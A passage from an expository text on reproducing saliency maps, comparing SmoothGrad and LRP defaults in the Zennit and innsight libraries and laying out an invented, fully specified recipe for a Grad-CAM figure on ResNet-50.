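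Defaults also differ between libraries. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that SmoothGrad averages 20 noisy copies by default in Zennit 0.5.1, compared with 50 in innsight, an R library described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). The random error is about 1.6 times as large with 20 copies as with 50. By default, innsight also explains the logit and sums the colour channels when it draws a heatmap, so its users make two of the choices discussed earlier without noticing.

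A difference in one version of LRP is more serious. When this version passes a unit's relevance $R$ back to its inputs, it treats positive and negative contributions $z_i$ separately:

$$R_i=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_i^+}{\sum_k z_k^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_i^-}{\sum_k z_k^-}\right)R,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2. *Feature salience* gives Zennit's defaults as $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-1$, while innsight uses 0.5 for both:

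| Contribution of the input | Relevance with Zennit's defaults | Relevance with innsight's defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The input that counted against the unit gets the lowest relevance with one library's defaults and the highest with the other's. Both calculations follow the formula, so testing for bugs would not reveal the problem.

### A specification for one Grad-CAM figure

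The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Grad-CAM in three short steps and says the result can be enlarged to the size of the input. The explanation is good, but two people who followed it could produce visibly different figures.

The specification below is an invented example for a figure with six photographs. It fills in the choices that the textbook description leaves open.

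| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-50 from torchvision 0.19.1 with PyTorch 2.4.1, weights IMAGENET1K_V1, in evaluation mode |
| Preprocessing | Shorter side resized to 256 pixels (bilinear, with antialiasing); central 224 by 224 crop; values scaled to 0–1; channel means 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 subtracted; result divided by 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 |
| Target output | Logit of the class with the highest probability; caption names the class |
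| Layer | Output of the last block of layer4, after the skip connection and final ReLU: 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells |
| Weights of the feature maps | Plain average of the gradient over the 49 cells; no smoothing and no averaging over altered images |
| Negative values | Set to zero once, after adding up the weighted feature maps and before enlarging |
| Upsampling | Bilinear to 224 by 224 pixels, with corners not aligned |
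| Colour scaling | Each heatmap divided by its own maximum, which the caption gives; an all-zero heatmap stays at zero; Matplotlib's viridis colours from 0 to 1, at 50% opacity over the cropped photograph |
| Choice of images | Six random files from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, drawn before making any heatmap; none replaced, even if misclassified; caption lists the file names |

A paper needs to name the weights it used because torchvision offers two sets for ResNet-50, with accuracies of about 76% and 81%. Eriksson and colleagues suspected that a similar change in weights had shifted their results.

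"The last convolutional layer" would also be ambiguous for a ResNet, where the last convolution comes before the skip connection and the final ReLU. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by giving the layer's name in the code. Choosing a much earlier layer makes a larger difference. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Grad-CAM maps of brain scans from the first two groups of layers were diffuse and did worse than those from later layers on all but one task.

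The order of the last steps, enlarging the heatmap and setting negative values to 0, also affects the picture. If two neighbouring cells have values of −3 and 1, enlarging first gives the point halfway between them a value of −1, which then becomes 0. Setting negative values to 0 first gives the same point a value of 0.5, so the highlighted area is wider.

Dividing each heatmap by its own maximum makes a heatmap that peaks at 0.5 look as bright as one that peaks at 8. The caption gives the maximum so that readers can tell a strong response from a weak one.

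Authors could also print the heatmap values. Each heatmap has only 49 numbers before it is enlarged, so an appendix could list all 294 numbers for the six heatmaps. A second team could compare its own values with these and tell whether a mismatch came from the computation or from the colours.
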